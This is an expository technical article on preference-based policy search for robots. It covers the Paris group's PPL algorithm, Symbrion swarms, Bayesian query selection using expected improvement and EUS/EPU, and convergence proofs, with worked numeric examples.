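# Preference-based policy search with actively chosen robot demonstrations

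## The problem: teaching a robot without a reward function or an example

Preference-based policy search trains robots through comparisons. A robot shows a person one of its attempts at a task, the person says whether it is better or worse than an earlier one, and a program uses the answers to estimate what the person wants and to pick the next attempt to show. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag built a series of systems that learn this way between 2011 and 2014 in TAO, a machine-learning group near Paris. They claimed that a few dozen comparisons can teach a competent behavior and that the method still works when the person sometimes gives the wrong answer.

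### The swarm-robotics case

The work grew out of Symbrion, a European project in swarm robotics, which tries to get reliable results from large numbers of small and possibly unreliable robots. According to the *SYMBRION* page of LRI, the Paris group's laboratory, the project ran from February 2008 to January 2013, and Schoenauer led the group's part. The project also funded Akrour's research. The University of York (2008), one of the partners, described the robots as slightly larger than sugar cubes. They were meant to drive separately or dock into one larger machine, an "organism". According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the system was intended for dangerous or uncertain places without people, such as space.

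*The Symbrion swarm-organism lifecycle* (Winfield, 2012) describes how such an organism forms. A "seed" robot sends out an infrared signal for the type of robot it needs, and a robot of that type follows the signal, lines up and docks. Only after docking does the new robot receive the body plan over a wired link and work out whether the organism needs another member. Every robot runs the same controller on its own sensor readings, and no central computer coordinates them.

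Winfield's colleagues wrote that procedure by hand. Having the robots learn a collective behavior instead is difficult because the goal is for the group, but the program runs in each robot. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), compare this to designing an ant's behavior so that the colony achieves a given task. The designer can't write a score for a single robot because they don't know how much each of its actions contributes to the group's result.

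The designer also can't show the robot what to do. In the words of the 2011 paper, a person "can hardly impersonate the swarm robot", and the designer usually doesn't know what the right individual behavior looks like. Simulation offers limited help because the computation it requires grows faster than the size of the swarm, and small manufacturing differences between real robots make its predictions inaccurate. But the designer can still watch two attempts and tell which went better, and the Paris group built on that ability.

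Robot swarms motivated the work, but the 2011 experiments used at most two simulated robots. Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, still listed the extension to swarms as future work.

### Policies, rewards and returns

At each time step, a robot is in some state and takes an action, such as setting its motor speeds. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state, or on what the robot senses of it. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the record of what the robot sensed and did. A demonstration is a run that the robot performs for someone to judge.

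In standard reinforcement learning the designer also supplies a reward, a number r(s) for every state s. The return of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ], with γ between 0 and 1.

The E stands for an average over many runs, which differ because wheels slip and sensors give wrong readings. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.73 to the return if the robot collects it at step 3, but only 0.12 at step 20.

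Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate how valuable each state is and derive actions from those estimates. Direct policy search instead adjusts the numbers that define the policy, scores the resulting behavior and keeps the changes that score well. In the 2011 paper, these numbers were the 121 weights of a small neural network that turned a robot's eight infrared readings into two motor commands.

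All of this requires a score, J. Sometimes there is a formula for J, and the search can follow its slope. In other cases a computer can calculate J for any policy, as with a program that plays Tetris, and the search works by trial and error. The Paris group had neither a formula nor a program for J, so they had to learn it from a person's judgments.

### What the person has to supply

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function from its user. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) that writing one takes a lot of knowledge about the task, because the reward affects the course of the learning as well as the final behavior. Akrour adds in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024) that slight changes to the reward can greatly change what the robot does, so designers often tune it by trial and error. Inverse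 reinforcement learning needs a good example instead. Ng and Russell define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng had in mind tasks such as driving, which people do well without being able to write down how they trade one aim against another. Comparing behaviors demands less of the user than writing a reward function or giving an example, because the user only has to recognize progress.

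Comparisons have other advantages over examples. The robot produces every demonstration, so its body can perform them all, whereas a human teacher moves and senses differently. The robot may also find a solution that its user would never have thought of. Akrour later judged that learning from human examples suits tasks people already know how to solve and leaves little room for novelty.

The drawback is that each answer provides little information. A good example contains a sequence of desirable states, while "better" or "worse" is a single bit, and the user has to watch a robot run to give it. The 2011 paper therefore limits the number of judgments to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

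The premise that nobody can give a swarm an example is also weaker than the Paris papers suggest. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) later applied inverse reinforcement learning to robot swarms, so providing an example seems to have been difficult in practice at the time, not impossible.

### The loop

Every algorithm in the series repeats the same cycle:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The user compares the demonstration with one or more others.
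3. The program fits a utility, a formula that scores behaviors, so that the behaviors the user preferred get the higher scores.
4. The program searches for a policy that looks promising under this learned utility, and the robot demonstrates it next.

The cycle ends when the user is satisfied. The papers up to 2013 call the user "the expert", although the role requires little expertise. In many of the experiments, a program replaces the user and answers using a fixed formula.

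Step 4 is where the method saves human effort, because the program can try many policies and discard them using its own scores before the user has to look at one. It also doesn't need to score every policy accurately. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag treat the learned utility as a means to a competent policy, so errors about behaviors that nobody would want do little harm.

The algorithms differ in the feedback the user gives at step 2. In the 2011 algorithm, the user ranked each new demonstration against all the earlier ones. Ranking t demonstrations gives t(t−1)/2 ordered pairs, so ten demonstrations give 45, but the user has to keep all ten robot runs in mind.

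From 2012 on, the user compared each new demonstration only with the one they had judged best so far, so each answer ranked only two demonstrations. If demonstrations 4 and 5 both lost to demonstration 3, the answers didn't show which of those two was worse.

A query can also consist of two new demonstrations. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) calls this setting "oblivious" because the user doesn't need to remember earlier runs. It uses "non-oblivious" for the setting where the user compares a new demonstration with the best earlier one from memory.

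*Interactive Robot Education*, a 2013 workshop paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, makes the case for comparing each new run with the incumbent. The user watches one new run per question instead of two, and the program searches for one policy instead of a pair. However, the most useful pair to ask about may not include the incumbent, and the user has to remember the incumbent well enough to compare it with the new run. The 2014 experiments used the incumbent format and left a comparison with the oblivious format to further work, so the series does not measure the drawbacks of this choice.

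### Searching in one space, judging in another

A robot needs weights to run, but its user cares only about what it does, so the program describes every policy in two spaces. Parameter space contains the possible settings of the numbers that define a policy, such as the 121 weights. Behavior space contains descriptions of what the robot does when it runs the policy.

The distance between two controllers' weights is not a reliable measure of how differently they make the robot behave. Suppose a robot meets a wall head-on and its network gives a turning command of −0.01, very slightly to the left. A tiny change to one weight makes the command +0.01. The robot now follows the wall the other way, and everything it meets afterwards is different. The 2012 paper uses a similar example, a tendency to turn left or right in front of an obstacle, to explain why a small change in the weights can have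 an arbitrarily large effect on behavior. Conversely, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but leaves the robot's behavior exactly the same.

A utility defined on the weights would therefore change abruptly, and a few dozen answers would not be enough to learn it. In the 2011 paper's maze task, a program that fitted a utility to the weights learned very little and saved the user no effort compared with a search that relied on the user's answers alone. Fitting the utility to behavior did save effort.

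Behavior space can't fully replace parameter space, because no general method converts a desired behavior into the weights that would produce it. The program has to propose weights, find out what behavior they produce, and score that behavior.

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli instead reasoned about the user's preferences directly in parameter space. Their method can draw new policies from its current estimate, as the Paris group acknowledges in its 2013 workshop paper. But each new answer takes more computation to process, because the program must run a policy many times to estimate how closely it resembles the two trajectories being compared.

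### Scoring a behavior

The papers represent a behavior as a list of numbers, u. In the 2011 and 2012 versions, each number is the fraction of time the robot spent in one kind of sensor-and-motor situation. A clustering procedure finds these situations in the robot's log. The utility is defined by a second list, w, with one weight per situation. A behavior's score, w·u, is the sum of each number in u multiplied by its weight.

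Take three situations: driving in the open, scraping along a wall, and facing another robot's lights. In run A the robot spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time in them, so u = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With w = (0.2, −0.5, 1.0), the score is

w·u = 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Run B, with u = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), scores 0.53, so a user with these weights prefers B. Since the same policy can produce a different run each time, a policy's utility is its average score over runs. Comparisons depend only on the proportions within w, since doubling every weight doubles every score and changes no preference. The 2013 and 2014 papers therefore fix the length of w at 1.

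A weighted sum is easy to fit from few answers, but it can't express everything a user might care about. For example, fractions of time don't capture the order of events. A robot that faces the lights and then wanders off gets the same score as one that wanders first and ends up facing them, but a user who wants the robots to dock would prefer the second.

The program has to infer w. One answer is never enough to determine it, as an example with only three possible users shows. Run C, with u = (0.9, 0, 0.1), is a third behavior that the user has not yet seen.

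| Possible w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.5, 1.0): mostly wants the lights | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| (0, −1, 0): only dislikes walls | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0): only likes open driving | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Before any question, each possibility has a probability of one third. Then the user prefers B to A. Someone who only likes open driving would have preferred A, so that possibility drops to zero if the user never makes mistakes. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, it drops to about 5% and the other two rise to about 47% each. A probability distribution over w likewise records the tastes the user might have and how plausible each one is after the answers so far. The 2013 and 2014 papers do this for every possible direction of w, starting with all of them equally probable.

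If the user makes no mistakes, two equally likely possibilities remain. B has the higher average score, 0.215 against 0.14 for C, but C is more useful to show next. C beats B under only one of the two possibilities, so the user's answer will show which is correct. A program that maximized the average score would keep choosing runs like B. From 2012 on, the Paris group chose demonstrations by their expected utility of selection, which is the average utility of whichever run the user ends up picking. The group took this criterion from research on recommendation systems.

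## 2007 to 2010: choosing a question by the value of the answer

When Akrour and colleagues began choosing demonstrations actively in 2012, they adapted two earlier methods, one for adjusting computer-generated images and one for recommending products. In both, a person can compare items but can't score them reliably, and a program tries to find an item the person likes with as few comparisons as possible.

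### Finding the right image from pairs

A graphics artist who wants a surface to look metallic has to set several parameters that interact unpredictably. The artist would recognize the right look but can't work out the settings that produce it. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a program that shows the user two images at a time and has them choose the better one.

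The program treats the user's liking for an image as an unknown function f(x) of the parameter settings x. It estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every x a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x). Similar settings get similar estimates, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the images the user has already judged. The assumption that similar settings give similar results suits images, because moving a slider slightly usually changes the picture slightly. Small changes to the weights of a robot's neural network don't reliably produce small changes in its behavior, so the Paris group couldn't apply the method directly to the weights.

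The model allows for wrong answers, which are most likely when two images are about equally good. The user prefers image r to image c with probability

Φ( (f(r) − f(c)) / (√2·σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the random error in the user's judgment of one image. Two equally good images give 50%, and a difference of √2·σ gives 84%.

To pick the next image, the program calculates the expected improvement: the average amount by which a new image would beat the best one so far, counting a worse image as zero. The 2007 paper prints the formula with the signs for minimizing a cost. For maximizing, it is

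EI(x) = (μ(x) − μmax)·Φ(d) + s(x)·φ(d), with d = (μ(x) − μmax) / s(x).

Here μmax is the highest estimate for any image the user has judged, and φ is the normal density, the bell curve. Suppose μmax is 1. A safe candidate with an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. A riskier one with an estimate of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has an expected improvement of 0.119. The program shows the riskier image because it has a real chance of being much better than any image judged so far, even though it is probably worse than the safe one.

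The user never reports a score, so μmax is an estimate. According to *qEUBO* (2023), a paper on choosing comparisons, Siivola and colleagues still measured improvement against this kind of estimate in 2021.

### Finding the best item is not the same as learning every preference

With expected improvement, the program skips regions where the user's liking is uncertain but almost certainly low. To learn f accurately everywhere, it would need to ask about those regions too. Brochu and colleagues compared the two aims by testing expected improvement against a rule that always showed the image with the largest s(x).

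They first used simulated users with known functions of two, four and six parameters, and ran each test 20 times with 50 comparisons per run. With two parameters, expected improvement did better after 20 comparisons than the uncertainty rule after 50. With six parameters, neither method came close to the best setting, though expected improvement got nearer. They thought it would be unacceptable to ask a real user for more than 50 comparisons.

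Five people then searched for a given target image among 38 materials, seeing two images at a time. One was always the image with the highest current estimate, and only the rule for choosing the other differed between trials. Expected improvement took 8.56 clicks on average over 50 trials. The uncertainty rule took 17.87, hardly better than the 18.40 for a rule that spread its images randomly but evenly over the parameter space. All three rules relied on a model of the user's taste. Paging through all 38 images two at a time needs no model and would find the target after 10 pages on average, so expected improvement saved less over paging than over the other two rules. Paging is impossible when the parameters vary continuously, but the study with people didn't test that case.

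Expected improvement picks only one image, so the program needs a rule for choosing the other image in the pair. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2009), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, tried three rules with simulated users. Pairing the new item with the winner of the previous comparison worked better than pairing it with a random earlier winner or with a second new item. They suspected that two new items often both lie in unexplored regions, which makes the answer hard to connect to earlier ones. This is evidence for the incumbent format that the Paris group adopted, although it comes from artificial functions with a few parameters.

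### Two values for the same set

A recommendation system often shows several products and lets the user choose. The user gets a product, and the program learns about the user's taste. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under broad conditions these two goals do not conflict, even though the safest products to recommend are not obviously the most informative ones to compare.

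Their result needs three definitions. An item u has the utility w·u, as a robot's behavior did, and the user's weights w are unknown. The expected utility of a single item is its average over the weights that are still possible:

EU(u) = E[w·u].

Now the program shows a set S and the user picks one item from it. The expected utility of selection is the average utility of the item the user picks:

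EUS(S) = Σ P(user picks u) × E[w·u | user picks u], summed over the items u in S.

The expected posterior utility instead lets the program use the answer to look for something better:

EPU(S) = Σ P(user picks u) × max over v of E[w·v | user picks u], summed over the items u in S.

The item v can come from anywhere in the catalogue, so EPU measures the value of S as a question. EUS measures its value as a recommendation, because the user keeps the item they pick. The expected value of information is EPU minus the expected utility of the best item the program could have recommended without asking. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) notes that Chajewska, Koller and Parr had already proposed asking the question with the greatest expected value of information.

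If the user always picks the best item in S, EUS simplifies to E[max over u in S of w·u].

For example, suppose w is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chance, and the three items are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6). A is worth 1 to the first type of user and 0 to the second, and B is worth the reverse, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. C is worth 0.6 to both types, so it is the best single recommendation.

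If the program shows C and A, the first type of user picks A and gets 1, while the second picks C and gets 0.6, so the EUS is 0.8. But the answer also reveals the user's type. If the user picks C, the program can then recommend B, which is worth 1 to them, so the EPU is 1.

| Set shown | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C and A | 0.8 | 1 |
| C and B | 0.8 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

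The best pair is A and B, even though neither is the best single item. Each is a risky choice alone, but every user likes at least one of them.

### Why the best EUS equals the best EPU

All three pairs in the table are equally good questions, and one of them, A and B, is also the best recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, give the full proof that such a set always exists. For a user who makes no mistakes, it runs as follows:

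1. For every set S, EPU(S) is at least EUS(S). After the answer, the program can always recommend the item the user just picked, and it may find a better one.
2. Take any set S. For each possible answer, find the item that the program would recommend after hearing it. Call the collection of these items S′.
3. EUS(S′) is at least EPU(S). EPU(S) is the average utility when the program shows S, hears the answer and hands over the matching item from S′. If the program shows S′ directly, the user can choose any item in S′, including that one. A user who makes no mistakes therefore does at least as well, whatever w is.
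4. Let S\* be the set with the highest EUS. For every set S, EUS(S\*) ≥ EUS(S′) ≥ EPU(S), so EUS(S\*) is at least as high as the best EPU. By step 1, EPU(S\*) is at least EUS(S\*), and it can't exceed the best EPU. All three are therefore equal.

If two answers lead to the same recommendation, S′ has fewer items than S, but adding any other items until the sizes match does not lower the EUS. In the example, if the original pair is C and A, the program recommends A when the user picks A and B when the user picks C. S′ therefore consists of A and B, and its EUS of 1 equals the EPU of the original pair.

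The converse is false, because C and A form one of the best questions but not the best recommendation. A program that maximizes EUS finds a set that is both a best question and the best recommendation, while one that maximizes EPU may find only a best question.

### EUS takes less computation

To calculate the EPU of a pair, a program has to search the whole catalogue twice, once for each answer. EUS requires only the utilities of the two items. Checking every pair from a catalogue of n items therefore takes roughly n³ steps for EPU and n² for EUS.

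The measured saving was smaller but still useful. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports 1,815 seconds for exact EPU and 405 for exact EUS on a database of 187 items. With 506 items, exact EPU took two weeks and exact EUS took two days. The difference matters more for a robot, because there is no catalogue of behaviors to search. Evaluating one possible question would mean running a separate policy search for each answer to find the best v.

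Two days is still too long for a user to wait, so the program can build the pair greedily. It first takes the item with the highest expected utility, then adds whichever item raises the EUS most. This took about one second on either database.

The greedy method works well because EUS is submodular, which means that an item adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For a given w, a new item adds only the amount by which it beats the best item already in the set, and the larger set's best item is at least as good. In the example, adding A to a set containing only B raises the EUS by 0.5, but adding A to a set containing B and C raises it by only 0.2, because C already gives the first type of user 0.6.

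Submodularity guarantees that a greedily built pair reaches at least 75% of the best possible EUS, provided that utilities are never negative. Let V be the EUS of the best pair:

1. V is at most the sum of the two items' expected utilities, so one of them has an expected utility of at least V/2. The greedy method starts with the best single item, which is at least as good. Call its expected utility g.
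2. Adding both items of the best pair to this first item would raise the EUS to at least V, a gain of at least V − g. By submodularity, one of the two must provide at least half of that gain when added alone.
3. The greedy pair therefore has an EUS of at least g + (V − g)/2 = (V + g)/2. Since g is at least V/2, this is at least 3V/4.

In the example, the greedy method starts with C and reaches an EUS of 0.8, which is 80% of the best possible. If C were (0.51, 0.51), it would still be the best single item, but the greedy pair would reach only 0.755. The 75% guarantee for the greedy method therefore can't be improved.

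The condition on negative utilities matters for robots because a robot that spends most of its time scraping a wall can have a negative score, as run A did for the user who only disliked walls. Adding a large enough constant to every score removes the negative values, but the 75% then refers to the shifted scores.

### What a program loses by keeping the incumbent

With the incumbent fixed in every pair, the Paris group used EUS to choose only the other demonstration. With a user who makes no mistakes, this is a form of expected improvement. If u\* is the incumbent,

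EUS({u, u\*}) = EU(u\*) + E[max(0, w·u − w·u\*)],

and the first term is the same for every candidate u. The difference from the image program is that the incumbent's utility varies with w here, where Brochu and colleagues used the fixed estimate μmax.

Suppose the robot has already demonstrated C, the best first guess. With C as the incumbent, the best available EUS is 0.8 instead of 1, and half of all users will pick C and have to wait for a further demonstration, B, to get what they want. Keeping C therefore takes more questions on average but fewer robot runs. Showing A and B takes two new runs, while keeping C takes one new run half of the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5.

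A less obvious loss is that the equivalence no longer holds. Step 2 of the proof replaces the items in S freely, and in the example it throws out C. If C has to stay, the set with the highest EUS is not necessarily the best question. An example that Viappiani and Boutilier work through for another purpose shows how far the two can diverge. It has five items with two features each, and a user who gives weight w to the first feature and 1 − w to the second, with all values of w between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose that item 5, with features (0.5, 0.3), happens to be the incumbent:

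| Item compared with item 5 | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1: (0.35, 0.68) | 0.536 | 0.646 |
| Item 2: (0.9, 0.2) | 0.560 | 0.631 |
| Item 3: (0, 0.75) | 0.507 | 0.673 |
| Item 4: (1, 0) | 0.556 | 0.662 |

A program that maximizes EUS would choose item 2, the least informative of the four. The user prefers item 2 to item 5 for 80% of the possible values of w, so the answer is fairly predictable. Item 3 splits the possibilities almost evenly and is the most informative, but it has the lowest EUS, so making a good recommendation again conflicts with asking a good question.

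Item 5 is a poor incumbent, as an early demonstration may well be. The loss is small when the incumbent is good. If item 2 is the incumbent, the best available pair has an EUS of 0.662 and an EPU of 0.672, compared with 0.674 on both measures for the best pair overall.

### Wrong answers

How much of this result holds when the user makes mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Viappiani and Boutilier first consider a user who picks each inferior item with a fixed probability, however much worse it is. The best EUS then still equals the best EPU, but only if the program may show fewer items than the maximum. Showing A and B has an EUS of 0.9 with a 10% error rate but only 0.55 with a 45% error rate, where the program does better to recommend C without asking.

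It is more realistic to assume that people make more mistakes when two items are close in utility. In the logistic model, a user picks the worse of two items with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)), where z is the difference in utility and a larger γ means a more reliable user. The average loss from a mistake is z/(1 + e^(γz)). This loss is small when z is small, because the items are almost equally good, and when z is large, because mistakes are rare. It never exceeds 0.279/γ, so the best EUS for pairs falls short of the best EPU by at most this amount.

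For a reliable user (γ = 10), the bound is 0.028, which is tight enough to be useful. With γ = 1 it is 0.279, which is too loose to be useful in the five-item example, where the best question improves the recommendation by only 0.020. At that noise level, the pair with the highest EUS differs from the pair with the highest EPU. In 2013, the Paris group derived a bound for its own model of user mistakes.

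The experiments used simulated users. On a database of 187 rental apartments, the greedy method found the best item in roughly 10 to 15 questions when users chose between two items and made no mistakes. When they chose among three, it needed 5 questions with slightly noisy answers and about 12 with noisier ones. On the 506-item housing database, with pairs and the noisier answers, it occasionally got stuck on an inferior item. The error-free tests favor the method somewhat, because the program started with the correct distribution of users' tastes, which a robot meeting a new user wouldn't have.

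### Only one question ahead

Both expected improvement and EPU value a question as if it were the last, so a program can ignore questions that help only when another question follows. Suppose a user has one of four equally likely tastes. One safe item is worth 0.6 to every user, and each taste has a specialized item worth 1 to users with that taste and nothing to the others. A question that narrows the four tastes down to two has no immediate value, because the safe item is still a better recommendation than a specialized item, which has an expected value of 0.5. But a second question can then identify the user's taste, and the program can recommend an item worth 1.

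A program that looks one question ahead would instead compare a specialized item with the safe one, which raises the expected utility to 0.7. A second question chosen the same way raises the expected utility to 0.8.

Planning the whole sequence would avoid this, but the program would have to consider every possible answer to every question, and every question it might ask next. Viappiani and Boutilier judge this impractical for any nontrivial problem. Even looking one question ahead took too much computation for the Paris group's robots. In 2012 the group replaced exact EUS with an approximation based on support vector machines, a standard method for learning from ranked examples.

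## 2011: preference-based policy learning

Akrour and colleagues presented the Paris group's first system, preference-based policy learning (PPL), at the European Conference on Machine Learning in 2011. It already used a support vector machine to fit its utility. The program looked for policies that scored well under the learned utility and also took the robot into unfamiliar situations, but it didn't choose demonstrations by the value of the user's answer. The user ranked each new demonstration against all the earlier ones.

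PPL was designed for robots that learn without a simulator, so the program had to describe behavior using only what the robot itself records. It couldn't use facts that only an outside observer has, such as the robot's position or its distance from another robot.

### From a log to a histogram

At every time step, the robot logs its sensor readings and motor commands. The robot in the maze and two-robot experiments had eight infrared sensors and two motors, so each log entry was a list of ten numbers. PPL compresses the log as the robot runs:

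1. The program compares the new entry with every entry it has stored so far. The distance between two entries is the largest difference in any one of the ten numbers.
2. If the new entry is farther than a tolerance ε from all the stored ones, the program stores it as a new "sensorimotor state".
3. At the end of the run, the program calculates for each state the fraction of time steps that lay within ε of it.

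These fractions form the list u that describes the behavior. Suppose ε is 0.45, as in the experiments, and the program has stored an entry with a front sensor reading of 0.1 and a speed of 0.8. An entry with 0.3 and 0.9 belongs to the same state, because the larger of the two differences, 0.2, is below ε. An entry with 0.7 and 0.8 starts a new state, because the sensor readings differ by 0.6.

The program builds its list of states from what the robot encounters, without anyone specifying what each state means. The list grows when a later policy leads the robot to a new one. Earlier demonstrations then get a zero for the new state, so the program can still compare them with later ones. An entry can lie within ε of two stored states and count toward both, so the fractions in the 2011 version can add up to more than 1.

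The idea came from earlier work in the same group. In *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010) used the same kind of clustering to make a simulated robot explore without any user. They warned that if the tolerance is too large, every entry falls into one state and all behaviors look the same, while if it is too small, almost every entry becomes its own state. In PPL, a tolerance that is too small would leave two runs with hardly any states in common, so the user's opinion of one would reveal almost nothing about the other.

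### Fitting the utility with a ranking support vector machine

To find the weights w, one for each sensorimotor state, PPL solves a standard optimization problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C·Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·uᵢ − w·uⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the user prefers uᵢ to uⱼ.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the sum runs over all ranked pairs. Without the ξ terms, the preferred run in each pair would have to score at least 1 more than the other. Any w that orders the runs correctly can meet that condition if scaled up enough, so the program looks for the shortest w that does. This is the same as fixing the length of w at 1 and maximizing the margin, which is the smallest gap in score between two ranked runs. With a wide margin, small changes in the behaviors don't reverse the ranking.

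Sometimes no w satisfies every pair, for instance because the user cares about something that a weighted sum can't express. The slack ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which a pair falls short of the required gap. If the slack is between 0 and 1, the two runs are in the right order but too close together, and if it is above 1, they are in the wrong order. The total slack is therefore never less than the number of pairs in the wrong order. Minimizing that number directly would be very hard computationally, while the problem above has a single best solution that standard software finds quickly. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized, and Akrour and colleagues set it to 1.

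In runs A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and B = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) from the first section, the three numbers are the time spent in the open, along a wall and facing another robot's lights. The user prefers B. The difference B − A is (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), and the shortest w that gives a gap of 1 is (−0.83, −0.83, 1.67). With C = 1, allowing some slack gives a lower objective value, and the solution is w = (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), with a gap of 0.24 and a slack of 0.76. The two weight vectors are proportional, so they rank all behaviors in the same way.

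This w penalizes open driving as much as scraping along walls, because B contained less of both. If the user likes open driving a little, that penalty is wrong, and only another demonstration can correct it. For example, the program gives run C = (0.9, 0, 0.1) the same score as A, although a user with the weights (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) would prefer C.

Each weight in w reflects how a state compares with what the user has seen so far, so it can fall as the robot improves. Leaving the starting area may get a high weight early on, when most runs never leave it, and a low one later, when all of them do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the estimate of a state's optimal value, which is the most reward a robot can still collect from there, can only rise as the robot discovers better policies.

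A state that no demonstration has visited gets a weight of zero. Every ranked run has a zero in that position, so a nonzero weight would make w longer without helping to satisfy any pair. The learned utility therefore doesn't reward the robot for visiting states it hasn't shown the user.

### Proposing policies and rewarding new ones

The program searches for the next demonstration with a (1+λ) evolution strategy, which makes λ random variations of one parent in each round (here λ = 7). The first parent is the best policy so far, and the program varies it by adding normally distributed noise to its network weights. The robot runs all seven variations, and the program turns each log into a list u and scores it. The best variation becomes the parent for the next round.

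The program multiplies the variance of the noise by 1.5 after an improvement and divides it by the fourth root of 1.5 after a failure, so four failures cancel out one improvement. In the maze, the search lasted ten rounds, or 70 robot runs, before the user saw one new demonstration.

The score has two parts:

F(u) = w·u + α·E(u).

E(u) is the diversity bonus, which makes up for the zero weights of undiscovered states. To calculate it, the program compares the set of states in the new run with the set in each archived demonstration. If a states occur only in the new run, b only in the archived one and c in both, their difference is

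Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c)·√(b + c)).

E(u) is the smallest difference Δ between the new run and any archived run, so a run gets a high bonus only if it differs from all of them. Two runs that visit the same states have a difference of −1. If each run visits 100 states, the difference is 0.5 when they share 50 and 2 when they share none.

The formula does not account for how long the robot spends in each state, so two runs with the same states in very different proportions count as identical. It can also give a large bonus to a robot that gets stuck early and discovers nothing, at least until the archive contains a similar failure. If an archived run visited 100 states and the new one visits only 10 of those, the difference is 2.53, higher than for two runs of equal size with no states in common.

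The weight α adapts to the user's answers. If the latest demonstration beats all earlier ones, the program multiplies α by a constant c greater than 1. Otherwise it divides α by the p-th root of c, so that p failures cancel one success. With c = 2 and p = 4, for example, a success doubles the weight and a failure divides it by about 1.19. Akrour and colleagues adapted the rule from evolution strategies, where a series of successes is a sign that the search can take bigger steps. The drawback is that a long series of failures shrinks the bonus, even when the search has failed because the learned utility doesn't lead it to anything new.

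The diversity bonus is the same for all new states, so a robot that gets stuck in a corner in a new way earns as much as one that finds the exit. In the previous section's image program, by contrast, a new item had a high expected improvement only if the user might like it. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues called the weighted sum a heuristic and replaced it.

### The first two demonstrations

PPL cannot learn a utility until the user has ranked two runs. Networks with random weights mostly produce dull behavior, such as a robot turning on the spot, and two dull runs are hard to rank. PPL therefore searches for a more interesting pair.

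The first demonstration is the one with the highest entropy,

−Σ uᵢ·log uᵢ,

summed over the sensorimotor states. A robot that spends the whole run in one state has an entropy of 0. One that divides its time evenly among 100 states has an entropy of 4.6. The second demonstration is the one that differs most from the first according to Δ. The user then sees two eventful runs with little overlap, and the answer affects the weights of many states at once. In the experiments, the program ran its evolution strategy for 20 rounds to find these runs.

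Delarboulas and colleagues had already used entropy as the only goal for a robot's controller. Their robots stayed near the walls of the arena, because all open areas look the same to a short-range sensor. They also pointed out that a robot could score well by "dancing" in front of a wall, and that entropy provides no guidance in an empty area, where there is only one thing to sense. PPL has the same problem in an empty room, where it would have no states to learn from, however good the user's judgment was.

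### A convergence proof for a chain of states

Akrour and colleagues proved that PPL finds the best policy in an artificial problem called RiverSwim, where a swimmer starts at the left end of a row of N states and has to reach the right end. A policy specifies left or right for each state. The swimmer moves right until it reaches a state where the policy specifies left, and never gets past that state. The number of that state, ℓ, fully describes the behavior, and the user always prefers the run with the higher ℓ. In the list u, the first ℓ numbers are 1 and the rest are 0.

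The proof has three steps. Suppose N is 10 and the user has ranked three runs, which reached states 2, 5 and 6.

The learned utility uses the shortest w that separates neighboring runs by 1, which divides each gap evenly among the states that make the difference. States 3, 4 and 5 get a weight of 1/3 each, state 6 gets 1, and all the others get 0. The three runs score 0, 1 and 2. A run that reaches state 7 is an improvement, but it scores 2, the same as the incumbent, because no demonstration has visited state 7.

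The diversity bonus then breaks the tie. Every archived run has a diversity of −1 because it is identical to a run in the archive, namely itself, and every new behavior has a higher diversity. The run that reaches state 7 therefore beats the incumbent for any positive α.

Finally, the search has to propose such a run. In this problem a random variation flips each of the N moves with probability 1/N. To get farther than the incumbent, it has to flip the move in state ℓ and leave the ℓ − 1 moves before it alone. The probability of this is

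(1/N)·(1 − 1/N)^(ℓ−1) ≥ (1/N)·(1 − 1/N)^(N−1) > 1/(eN),

where e is about 2.718. The search therefore needs at most eN variations on average to find the next improvement, or 272 in a chain of 100 states.

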